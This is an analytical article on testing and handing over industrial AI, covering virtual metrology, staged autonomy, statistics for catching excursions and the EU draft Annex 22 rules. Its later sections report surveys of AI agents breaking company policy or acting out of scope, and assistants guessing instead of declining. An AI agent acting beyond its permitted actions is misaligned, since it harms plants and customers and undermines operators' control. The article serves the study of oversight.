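Drift makes this even harder. The Merck results favour learning from recent data, and 100 batches were enough to train the model. But 100 past errors can't support any level above 100/101, which leaves a risk of about 1%, four times too high. A busy fab collects measurements much faster than a chemical plant, but once an engineer divides them by machine, chamber and recipe, she may again have only a few hundred since the last major maintenance.

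Applying the same threshold to the earlier example shows that a detection rate of 80% can be too low. In that example, 50 of 1,000 batches were bad and the intervals caught 40. We assume that every out-of-control batch is a costly fault, which is pessimistic, and that only 5% of good batches raise a false alarm. Of the roughly 912 batches without a flag, ten are then bad, or 1.1%. Measuring only the flagged batches would cost about €4,400, and the ten missed faults would cost another €200,000. Measuring all 1,000 batches would cost €50,000. At these prices, relying on the flags would be cheaper than measuring every batch only if fewer than about 1.2% of batches were bad.

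In practice, costs vary. A long queue at the metrology tool makes each measurement more expensive, and a later inspection may catch a fault before it has cost €20,000. But a measurement also protects later lots and provides a prediction error for the next calibration, so a fab should keep measuring some lots even when the predicted risk is below the threshold.

### Fourteen runs of a phototransistor

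Small production lines can't collect hundreds of errors. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a case at a research fab in Trento, Italy. A phototransistor converts light into current and amplifies it. The researchers wanted to predict this amplification, called gain, from the recipe before the fab started a run. A run takes months, and the fab had records of only 13 or 14 runs, depending on how the researchers treated one with missing data.

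About half of the variation in gain was between runs, but this estimate is rough because there were so few runs (95% interval 3% to 74%). Gain also varied with a wafer's position in its run, rising strongly with position in one run and falling in three others, so a model with one slope for all the runs would describe none of them well.

This affected the tests of the model. The researchers used a Gaussian process, whose stated uncertainty grows as a recipe gets further from those in the training data. On wafers from runs partly included in the training data, it explained 45% to 50% of the variation in gain. When they held back entire runs, it did worse, on average, than always predicting the held-back run's mean gain. This comparison is harsh because nobody knows a run's mean in advance. Still, an engineer who saw only the first test would expect far too much of the model on her next run.

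For conformal intervals, the engineer could gather more than 200 errors by mixing wafers from all 13 runs, but those errors wouldn't represent a new run. If she counted one error per run, the 13 errors would support a coverage level no higher than 13/14, or about 93%.

Amirabgir and colleagues turned the stated uncertainty into three trust labels. A prediction is labeled HIGH if its uncertainty is at most 1.2 times the typical value for the training data, MEDIUM if it is up to 1.5 times, and LOW beyond that. They say HIGH means only that the fab has made comparable recipes before, and doesn't guarantee that the true gain will fall in any particular range. An engineer in a hurry could easily read "HIGH trust" as a statement about accuracy, so "Similar recipes on record" would be a better name.

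### Assistants that guess

More engineers will probably get such predictions through an assistant built on a language model, so it matters whether the assistant indicates when it lacks the information to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this from Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it answers partially or declines to answer.

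The rates differ widely. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. The questions changed between the two versions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. If an assistant can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 51% means about ten wrong answers among the other 20, and 4% means about one.

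A model can get a low rate by declining often, so a low rate doesn't mean that it answers many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, comes third with 8%. The test covers general knowledge, and no public benchmark includes a particular fab's recipes or maintenance log. An assistant that can look these up may guess less often than the test suggests, or it may guess when it fails to find the right record.

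The researchers in Trento designed their assistant to limit guessing. Engineers type a question in ordinary language, and a language model, Llama 3.1, identifies whether they want a prediction for a recipe or a recipe for a target gain. It then passes the request to the statistical models, which produce every gain value, recipe and trust label. The assistant must prompt the engineer for any missing input. It runs on a local computer, so no recipe leaves the institute.

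The language model can still misread a question and send the wrong recipe to the statistical model, which would then return a correct prediction for a recipe the engineer didn't ask about. The assistant therefore shows both the answer and the values it sent to the statistical model. Amirabgir and colleagues haven't yet run a controlled study of how well the assistant handles conversation or whether engineers look at those values.

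## Parallel running and staged handover in working plants

Merck and the research fab in Trento tested their models on completed runs. Parallel running, which the Infineon engineers asked for, tests a model on live production instead. A plant can then hand over the decision in stages. The table combines the steps ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, took at one of its plants with the checks fabs already make on gauges and machines.

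| Stage and who decides | What the plant compares | What permits the next stage | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running: the old procedure | AI outputs with measurements of the same lots | Errors within a preset limit, also after maintenance; few false alarms | A missed excursion, or errors nobody can explain |
| Advisory mode: the engineer | Results of accepted advice with results of her own settings | Accepted advice does at least as well; no rejected advice would have ruined product | Repeated bad advice, or engineers who accept it without looking |
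| Closed loop within fixed bounds: the software | Measured results with the target, and with machines still under the old control | Steady results through maintenance and product changes | Off-target product, settings that keep reaching a bound, or an operator who takes over |
| Wider autonomy: the software, for more settings or machines | Each addition separately, starting with parallel running | – | Any action the plant hasn't permitted |

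The model's record in advisory mode can easily look too good, because the fab sees results only for the settings the engineer accepted, and she will have rejected the worst ones. During parallel running, the fab can check the model's prediction for every lot it measures. Once the loop is closed, the model's settings will be applied without the engineer's review. Before closing it, the fab should therefore work out what each rejected recommendation would have done to the wafers. It could try the doubtful ones on test wafers.

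A high acceptance rate can also mean that people have stopped checking. To find out, a fab could occasionally show engineers a recommendation it knows is wrong, with the software set to block it from reaching the machine. The fab could also keep engineers involved by offering them a choice. Semiconductor Engineering recommends showing ranked options with their trade-offs, such as speed against risk, and letting engineers edit the settings. The fab would also learn more from these choices and edits than from a record of acceptances.

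A closed loop needs a bound on each change, to give engineers time to notice a fault, and a bound on the setting itself, to limit the damage if they don't. Suppose the deposition step runs for 50 seconds at 2 nanometres a second, and the software may change the time by at most 0.1 seconds per lot. If a faulty model shortened every run by that much, the film would lose 0.2 nanometres each time and reach the lower specification limit of 97 nanometres after 15 lots. A second bound that keeps the time between 49 and 51 seconds would stop the drift after ten lots, with the film at 98 nanometres. Neither bound helps much if the chamber itself has shifted.

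### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, in a distillation column in Yokkaichi. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't managed this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk that year in which the company's Yoshiro Sakura described how an AI took over the work. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the coverage.

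The AI learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a score for the results in a simulator built from plant data, where mistakes had no consequences. Engineers then examined its behaviour and trained it further if an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. It is hard to know whether six months was the right length, because engineers can't replay the handover in a working plant as Lam's researchers did in their game.

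The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that operators never took over manually and the plant made no off-specification product in those 840 hours. At their old pace, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time, but successive rounds are too alike to count as separate tests, and five winter weeks can't show how the AI performs in summer. The longer run that followed was more informative because outside temperatures varied by about 40°C and the composition of the raw material changed daily.

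Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms and automatic safety shutdowns stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and go back to conventional control. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the 35 days to ask if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. He doesn't say what he told them. If he talked them out of it, those calls partly explain why there were no manual takeovers, and a plant that wants to count takeovers as evidence should tell operators that they can stop the system without asking.

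Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. This figure compares the column with its own past, since no similar column stayed under manual control at the same time. It is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's consumption. ENEOS could have made a fairer comparison by alternating between the AI and the operators each week, although the operators might have lost some practice during the AI's weeks. By 2026, the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

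### What 59 caught excursions prove

A year without trouble sounds convincing, but how much it proves depends on how many faults occurred during that year. Suppose a fab runs a new alarm system in parallel and wants to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of excursions. If it really missed 5%, its chance of catching n excursions in a row would be

0.95ⁿ

A system that misses 5% of excursions would still have a 5.1% chance of catching 58 in a row and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. So the system has to catch 59 in a row before the fab can rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If one lot in 200 has an excursion, that takes about 59 × 200 = 11,800 lots. At 40 lots a day through the step, that would take almost ten months.

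A good system can still fail this test. One that misses only 1% of excursions has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The fab could allow one miss, but then it needs 93 excursions, or 18,600 lots. It has to choose the rule before the test starts. If engineers restart the count after every miss, even a poor system will pass eventually.

| Required miss rate | Misses allowed | Excursions needed | Lots needed | Time at 40 lots a day |
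|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0 | 59 | 11,800 | 10 months |
| Below 5% | 1 | 93 | 18,600 | 15 months |
| Below 1% | 0 | 299 | 59,800 | 4 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation treats each bad lot as a separate test, and a leaking valve that spoils three lots in a row gives the system only one fault to find. If every excursion spoiled three lots, and one lot in 200 were still bad, 59 excursions would take 35,400 lots. The fab can also score the system only on lots it measures, because it has to know which ones were bad. During parallel running, it should measure more lots than usual, even if it hopes that virtual metrology will later let it measure fewer.

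False alarms are much quicker to assess, because nearly every lot is good. If 299 good lots pass without a false alarm, which would take about eight days at 40 lots a day, the fab can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The fab needs this check because a system that raised an alarm on every lot would catch all 59 excursions. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 117 false alarms in 11,800 lots, or about two for every real excursion.

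A fab could more easily test whether the AI is better than its existing procedure at catching excursions. Only excursions that one catches and the other misses count in this comparison. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to catch such an excursion, so the AI would have a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of catching the first five. If it did catch all five, that would be fairly good evidence that it is better, but it wouldn't show how many excursions both miss.

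### Seeded faults and replayed excursions

Engineers can cause excursions deliberately rather than wait for 59 to occur. They might set the chamber pressure slightly too high, reduce a gas flow or shorten the deposition time, then run test wafers and see whether the system raises an alarm. With a few machine hours each day, they could test 59 of these seeded faults in weeks. A cheaper method is to alter recorded sensor data, for example by adding a small offset to the pressure. But a real pressure fault would probably affect other sensors too, and the altered data won't show this unless the engineers know how to change those readings as well.

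Both methods test only faults that somebody thought of. If the system catches all 59, the fab can claim a miss rate below 5% for faults like those, but it has learned little about whether the system would catch a badly fitted O-ring if no seeded fault resembles one. The engineers also choose the size of each fault, so they can make the test too easy. They should include faults near the smallest size that would harm the product.

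To test the model on real faults, the fab replays archived sensor data from past excursions in date order and records when the model would have raised an alarm. The model must not have been trained on those excursions, and it may use only data that was available at the time. If a thickness measurement arrived two days after the lot left the chamber, the fab has to withhold it for two days in the replay. Otherwise the model will seem to predict faults that the fab already knew about.

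The archive lists only the excursions that the fab found. Replay can therefore show that the AI would have found the same ones sooner, but not how it performs on faults that nobody noticed, which may well have been the difficult ones. Replay also doesn't test the response to an alarm, and it can't properly test a closed loop, because different settings would have produced different wafers.

These shortcuts are still worth using first because they can rule out a bad system within weeks. Engineers can then focus live running on what the shortcuts leave out: false alarms over a long period, late or missing data, and whether anyone responds to an alarm at night.

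### When the earlier record no longer applies

The fab's record covers one version of the model, certain products and chambers in a certain condition. If any of these changes, the record becomes weaker evidence.

A retrained model may be more accurate on average and still miss an excursion that the old one would have caught. The fab can replay past excursions on both versions, provided it has kept some out of the training data. It can also keep acting on the old version's output while the new one runs in parallel. At Merck, the best results came from retraining every five batches, but at that rate no version runs long enough to build up a record. A fab that works this way has to qualify the updating procedure instead. It would set fixed rules for choosing training data, give every new version the same test, and keep the previous version ready.

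ENEOS kept a fallback of this kind. Staff said they could return to the current model if the next one didn't work. It is less clear which model produced which results. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. But it later wrote that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Perhaps the old model could have continued and the team replaced it anyway, or the announcement meant a different shutdown. In either case, one version was in use for the 35 days and another for most of the year that followed.

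After a technician services a chamber, the fab can also use the chamber's qualification measurements to check the model. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 nanometres, and the fab measures each of the next 20 lots. The average error is then accurate to about ±0.18 nanometres, so engineers should notice if the service has shifted the predictions by 0.3 nanometres. But if one lot in 200 has an excursion, there is only a 10% chance that the 20 lots include one, so engineers would have to repeat some of the seeded faults to test the alarm system.

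New products are a constant problem for foundries, which make chips to many customers' designs. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced process control by machine learning-based virtual metrology*, added chip design features to the model's inputs and updated the model in response to prediction errors. In control simulations, this reduced variation in film thickness. The fab can detect a prediction error only by measuring the wafer, so the first lots of a new product still need measurement. It would be sensible to return a closed loop to advisory mode for those lots.

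### A trial on 24 wafers

Before running the heatmap experiment at Siemens, Julian Senoner tested AI advice in a chip factory. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes this work with Hitachi ABB Power Grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where a power transistor goes through 200 steps. The researchers trained a model to predict yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, using 3,614 measurements and settings from each of 1,197 past batches. They then used SHAP to rank the steps by how much each contributed to variation in yield. An implantation step, which shoots impurities into the silicon, ranked first, and an etching step ranked second.

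The process engineers couldn't directly change the measurements ranked as important, so they suggested sending wafers to different machines. The model then picked the most promising of three implanters and the most promising of four etchers. Capacity was tight, and the company agreed to test only these two changes, on one batch of 24 wafers. It divided the batch into four groups of six and treated them identically at all other steps. The table gives each group's yield, rescaled so that the worst past batch scores 0 and the best scores 100.

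| | Etcher with the worst record | Etcher the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Implanter with the worst record | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Implanter the model chose | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The etcher made most of the difference. Once the wafers went through the better etcher, changing the implanter added only 0.3 points. The model had ranked implantation first because the fab had used its poor implanters more often. When shown the results, the company's experts suggested physical causes: one type of etcher scratched wafers while loading them, and two of the implanters were prone to particles. SHAP hadn't identified either cause, but it had narrowed the engineers' search from 200 steps to two.

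The headline result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, compares the six wafers that received both changes with the average past batch, which scored 82.1, rather than with the control group. About half of all past batches scored above 85.5, so those six wafers did about as well as a typical batch. The trial is good evidence that the machines differed, but weaker evidence of how much the fab gains by choosing between them.

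Hitachi ABB then used the method on a second product and changed two etching steps that its usual tools hadn't identified. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This rollout had no control group, and the company had picked the product because its yield was poor, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. In both cases, the AI was only advisory; engineers devised the changes, and the company decided which ones to make.

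The method also can't identify causes that never vary in the data. Senoner and colleagues give the example of a baking step that always runs at the same wrong temperature. The model has no batches baked at a better temperature for comparison, so engineers have to vary the temperature deliberately to find out whether it is the cause.

### Fifty million predicted wafers at SK hynix

The Korean memory maker SK hynix uses virtual metrology on a far larger scale. Its system, Panoptes VM, comes from Gauss Labs, a start-up it has invested in. SK hynix (2023) announced that the system had been running in thin-film deposition since December 2022 and had reduced process variability by 21.5% on average. A later report, Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*, puts the improvement at about 29% and the number of wafers at more than 50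 million.

This is well beyond a pilot project, but the number of predictions doesn't measure their accuracy. The headline figures have no comparison group, so they don't separate the effect of the AI from that of other improvements to the process. The size of the improvement also depends on what "variability" means. If a film's thickness had a standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres, a 29% reduction in standard deviation would bring it down to about 0.36, but a 29% reduction in variance would bring it down only to about 0.42.

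Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* reports that SK hynix achieved the 29% by connecting the predictions to its process control. That would be a closed loop, which Jones and Abbas didn't find in published research. The same article describes process control as a use SK hynix still plans to expand into, so the loop may have covered only part of production at that point. Other fabs would learn more from the limits on such a controller than from the number of wafers, but companies seldom publish those limits.

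### Agents for water and cooling at Intel

Intel uses AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, to help run the systems that supply its fabs with ultrapure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. These systems don't process wafers, but a fault in one of them can contaminate many wafers or stop a line. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026), an Intel white paper published in January, describes the project.

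When one agent detects something unusual, other agents look for the cause, check for spare parts and draft a work order, which a person has to approve. Actions that carry chemical, electrical or environmental risks also need human approval. Each anomaly gets a score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the system calls for an investigation, and above 85 it raises an alert. Above 95, it can act automatically, for example by creating a work order, which seems to conflict with the rule that a person approves every work order. An unnecessary work order only wastes a technician's time, so a fab could reasonably automate work orders before it lets an agent open a valve. Bradley and colleagues say that operators became more confident when the AI started by proposing actions for them to approve.

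The two best-known figures, 30% faster anomaly detection and savings of $7.5 million a year, refer to different things in the white paper. The 30% is for ultrapure water systems, compared with traditional automation. The $7.5 million is Intel's estimate of what it will save by monitoring organic carbon in the water, where models forecast problems up to 90 days ahead instead of 30. This estimate depends on how many excursions Intel would otherwise have had, which nobody can observe directly. Seeq, which supplies the analytics software, combines the two figures and advertises about $7.5 million in "annual savings from 30% faster anomaly detection".

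The evidence is also older than it sounds. In *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, a Korean newspaper article published in October, 이 (2026) attributed both figures to the previous eight months of use, but both had already appeared in the January white paper.

The white paper doesn't describe a comparison group, such as a similar fab without the agents. It reports that one set of models combining statistical control with deep learning detected more than 97% of anomalies, but not how many anomalies there were. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 3%, Intel would need at least 99 detections in a row. The chilled-water models keep relearning what is normal without manual recalibration. This saves work, but if a chiller deteriorates slowly enough, the model may learn to treat the deterioration as normal. A physical reference that the model can't relearn would guard against this.

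Intel plans "lights-out" facilities by 2029–2030, still with some human oversight. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, is more cautious in its notice for a September Intel session, which describes "semi-autonomous" maintenance with human oversight at every step. For now, the project is mostly in advisory mode.

### Systems that people turned off and agents that went too far

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that use or sell the AI, and even the academic study needed its host's cooperation. A company that withdraws a system has little reason to announce it, so nobody can work out from published cases how often a handover succeeds.

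The reports of failure are mostly brief. Tan and Hoffmann describe operators who turn software off, and Vegter and colleagues describe operators who stopped logging in, but neither group counted how often this happens. Plants could easily count these cases by logging every time someone turns the AI off, with the reason and what happened next. An operator who stops a system because it is about to ruin a batch is doing what the plant wants, but the plant also needs to know when operators stop it because it is annoying, which is a different problem.

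Turning the AI off also has risks. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* points out that operators of a highly automated plant may have to step in only when the automation has failed, which can be the worst possible moment. They may not know whether the cause is a malfunction or a cyberattack. If they haven't run the process by hand for a year, the right to take over may not help them much. A plant that moves to a closed loop should therefore schedule some manual running, just as it schedules alarm tests.

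Manual work carries risks too, though. The same review cites an industry survey that attributes about half of all deviations in biopharmaceutical processes to human error. A deviation costs $25,000 to $55,000 on average, and can cost more than $1 million if the plant loses product. At Emergent BioSolutions, a human error led to the destruction of 15 million vaccine doses. Before a plant sends its AI back a stage for one mistake, it should check how often people make the same mistake.

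With agents, there is the further problem that they may do something nobody asked for. In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, 31% had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). In Britain, the figure was 53%. The poll was for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports an even higher figure from another survey, though acting out of scope is a looser description than breaking policy with consequences. Both surveys cover companies in general, so they don't show how often this happens in factories. Trade journalists have started to ask, and in October Wilk, Scimeca and colleagues (2026) headlined a column *Are Rogue AI Agents Pushing the Buttons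 on Your Shop Floor?*

The question matters more as agents get access to more equipment. NVIDIA (2026) published a reference design in which a "factory manager" agent coordinates several others on a circuit-board line. After an inspection alert, the agents arrange a second inspection, have a robot take the board to rework, write a report on the cause, and recommend a correction. The developers define which decisions an operator must review.

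A numerical bound is enough for a controller that can change only the deposition time, but not for an agent that can also move boards, create work orders and send commands to machines. Such an agent could do harm through an action that nobody thought to forbid, so listing the actions it may take and having the factory's access controls block all others is safer than relying on written instructions to the agent. The plant can test those controls before the handover by connecting the agent to a copy of the plant's systems and giving it tasks that require an action not on the list.

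## What drug-manufacturing and AI rules require before AI is used in production

A chip factory can decide how long to run an AI system in parallel and how many errors to tolerate. Drugmakers have less freedom because they must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and government inspectors check that they do. In July 2025, European regulators published draft GMP rules for AI, and many clauses are close to what the Infineon engineers asked for.

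Drug-manufacturing rules don't apply to chip factories, but they are still useful there. Their drafters had to turn general aims into requirements an inspector can check, and drugmakers have since pointed out which requirements would be hard to follow.

### The draft Annex 22

The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft of *Annex 22* with PIC/S, an international network of drug inspectorates. It covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This would include a model that decides which vials to reject, but not one that helps write training slides.

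| What the Infineon engineers asked for | Closest clause in the draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement with physical measurements | The model performs at least as well as the process it replaces | The plant has to know how well the old process performs |
| Validation from outside the system | Developers have no access to the test data | The testers can be colleagues |
| Allowance for differences between machines | Separate test results for subgroups, such as sites or equipment | Little |
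| A confidence measure | The system logs a confidence score during testing and may answer "undecided" in use | No duty to show the engineer the score |
| A data-sufficiency indicator | Regular checks that inputs stay within the range the plant described | Covers the data as a whole, not each prediction |
| Awareness of maintenance and new products | Staff evaluate every change and decide whether to retest | People have to notice the change, not the model |
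| An alert when the model needs re-verification | Regular monitoring of performance | No set interval and no automatic alert |
| An explanation that shows where to look | A record of the features behind each test result | Serves the people who approve the model |
| Responsibility settled in advance | Defined responsibilities for everyone involved | Doesn't settle who answers for a bad batch |

The rules have no separate clause on parallel running, the engineers' first request. But test data count as independent if the plant collects them after training has finished, and parallel running is an easy way to collect such data.

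Before testing starts, a process expert must describe the model's purpose and the inputs it will receive, including rare ones. For a deposition step, she would list the recipes, the chambers, the usual pressure range and the first lots after maintenance. She is also responsible for the acceptance criteria, and someone must approve the description and the criteria in advance. This gives the process engineer's counterpart in a drug plant more authority than the Infineon engineers claimed for themselves.

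### Passing the test

The rule that a model must do at least as well as the old process can be hard to apply because test results vary by chance. Suppose human inspectors find 90% of cracked vials, and a model finds 92 of the 100 cracked vials in its test. A model that finds only 86% in the long run would still do this well about one time in 20. The draft calls for a test set large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no figure, so a manufacturer and a regulatory inspector could disagree about whether this model has passed.

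Many plants couldn't state the first figure. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, said in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that it can't be compared directly with the old one.

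Testing each subgroup separately requires more test cases. If a fab had to catch 59 excursions in a row for each of four chambers, it would need 236 excursions in total.

The clauses on test data are the most detailed. Staff who have seen the test data shouldn't help to train the model. If a plant is too small for that, someone who has seen the data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The plant also records how many times it has used each set of test data. This is sensible because a team that tests 20 versions of a model on the same data and keeps the best one will overestimate how well it performs, even if all 20 are equally good.

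The draft also bars using the same physical object for training and for the final test, unless the features are independent. A fab should also hold back whole runs for the test, because a test that splits runs could satisfy this clause and still mislead. The gain model in Trento looked useful until the researchers held back whole runs, even though no wafer had been in both the training and the test data.

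### Explanations for the approver

The draft and the interviews differ most on explanations. PIC/S recommends SHAP, the similar method LIME, or heatmaps, but none of the four Infineon engineers asked for attribution scores.

The engineers wanted help finding a fault, whereas the draft requires the system to record the features that contributed to its decisions during testing, and someone to review them before approving the results. If a vial inspection model relies mainly on a reflection from the lamp, a heatmap can reveal this, even though it doesn't show why a vial cracked. Attribution is much better suited to this review than to finding faults. But a plant could satisfy the clause without giving its operators any explanation.

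The clause on confidence scores lets the manufacturer choose how to calculate them. If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model output "undecided" instead of a guess. ISPE proposed requiring score logging only for models that sort items into classes, arguing that the draft's phrase "predict or classify" is ambiguous. That would clarify the wording, but it would also remove the logging requirement for models that predict a number, such as a film thickness.

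### Testing the model less and watching the person more

Under the draft, a manufacturer can test an advisory model less thoroughly if a person makes the decision, but it should then write that person's responsibility into the intended use, monitor how consistently the person performs, and keep records. In a critical process, the person may have to check every output.

Reviewers can check every output and still miss a serious error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool sorted deviations (departures from procedure) by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products,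 but this site did packaging. When words like "sterile" were missing, the tool lowered the risk rating, and some of those deviations should have been rated high.

No one noticed the error until someone compared a few months of results by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. The draft's subgroup clause, which gives geographical site as an example, would have led to the same check earlier. A fab that moves a virtual-metrology model to a new chamber could make the same mistake, and engineers who approve one lot at a time would have trouble noticing it.

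ISPE objected that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It pointed to automated monitoring that flags anomalies for an expert, so that people review outputs only where necessary. Such monitoring could have caught the packaging error only if someone had programmed it to compare sites.

### Should generative and adaptive models be allowed?

Most of the controversy is about the models the draft excludes. It covers only models that are both static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (they always return the same output for the same input). All others, including generative AI and large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In less critical work, qualified staff may use them if they take responsibility for checking the output.

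The word "deterministic" in the draft doesn't exclude models whose predictions include an uncertainty range. A model that predicts 100.4 nanometres, plus or minus 0.3, is deterministic as long as the same input always produces the same output. The draft does exclude a virtual-metrology model that corrects itself after every wafer, like the one Choi and colleagues tested on production data. Retraining every five batches, as in the Merck tests, is a borderline case. Each version is static while in use, but staff would have to evaluate every update and either retest the model or justify not doing so.

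Drapeau thinks the ban may not survive, but he also gives the most useful account of why language models fit the draft so badly:

- A manufacturer can't prove that its test cases are new to the model if it doesn't know what the supplier trained the model on.
- A language model that explains its answer produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached that answer.
- The probability it assigns to its words doesn't measure whether a statement is true.
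- A supplier that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer noticing.

A manufacturer can solve the last problem by running a downloaded model on its own computers, as the researchers in Trento did with Llama 3.1. It can also make the output more repeatable by having the model always choose the most probable word, but neither step would solve the first three problems.

The industry's main argument against the ban is that risk depends on a model's use rather than its type. ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use generative and adaptive models in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously. It criticises the division into critical and non-critical uses as too crude, and notes that existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact. This criticism is fair, because a language model that retrieves old deviation reports for an investigator and one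 that decides whether to release a batch could both have a direct impact on quality, but a mistake by the second would do far more harm.

ISPE's proposed replacements for the usual accuracy measures are less convincing. They include the Brier score, which measures how well stated probabilities match what happened, and coherence, meaning logical consistency. A plant needs cases with known answers to calculate the Brier score, so it again has to worry about whether the model has already seen them. A report can also be coherent and still identify the wrong valve as the cause of a problem.

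Drapeau argues that drugmakers already depend on people, who are highly variable. They train and test staff and make a named person responsible, rather than expecting staff to be deterministic. He would therefore qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and check, for example, whether she notices a made-up reference when she is short of time. If the version or the task changed, she would have to qualify again. His proposal resembles a fab occasionally showing its engineers a recommendation known to be wrong. He admits that a problem remains because the reviewer sees only the finished text, which sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

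### The 2026 workshop and the state of the text

EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. In an interview published in May (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact and the available safeguards instead of by its type.

A two-day workshop addressed the question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafters on 1 July. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* show that concerns remained about how reliably guardrails (controls that block or catch bad outputs) can stop a model from inventing data, whether they still work after the model changes, and who steps in when they fail. Another question was whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

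EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics, although the invited experts also included academics and other regulators. The drafters will therefore have heard a more detailed case for loosening the ban than for keeping it, unless critics spoke up in the discussions.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the European Commission. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that the inspectors plan to finish it alongside revised rules for computerised systems, which drew around 2,900 comments. The Commission must then publish the text, so drugmakers may well start 2027 without a final version. Until it is published, the draft's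 exclusion of generative and adaptive models is only a proposal.

### An AI agent that never mentioned validation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already acted against a drugmaker over its use of AI. It inspected a small manufacturer of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025 and sent the firm a warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, the documents that set out how to make and check each batch.

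The FDA cited the firm for failing to properly review the documents for accuracy and compliance, not for using AI. The firm had also distributed products without first validating its process, which means showing that the process reliably makes what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

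US rules make a drugmaker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures, whether a person or AI wrote them. The FDA faulted one drugmaker's quality unit for failing to ensure that staff reviewed batch records before release and that the plant had adequate process controls. That company has stopped making drugs. If it resumes production and uses AI to write specifications or procedures, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear every output or recommendation from an AI agent.

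According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether a system was a medical device. With this letter, the agency has begun to look at how manufacturers use AI, but the case is extreme and may not show what the agency will expect of a competent manufacturer. The investigator found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. Such a firm might have skipped validation even if it had not used AI.

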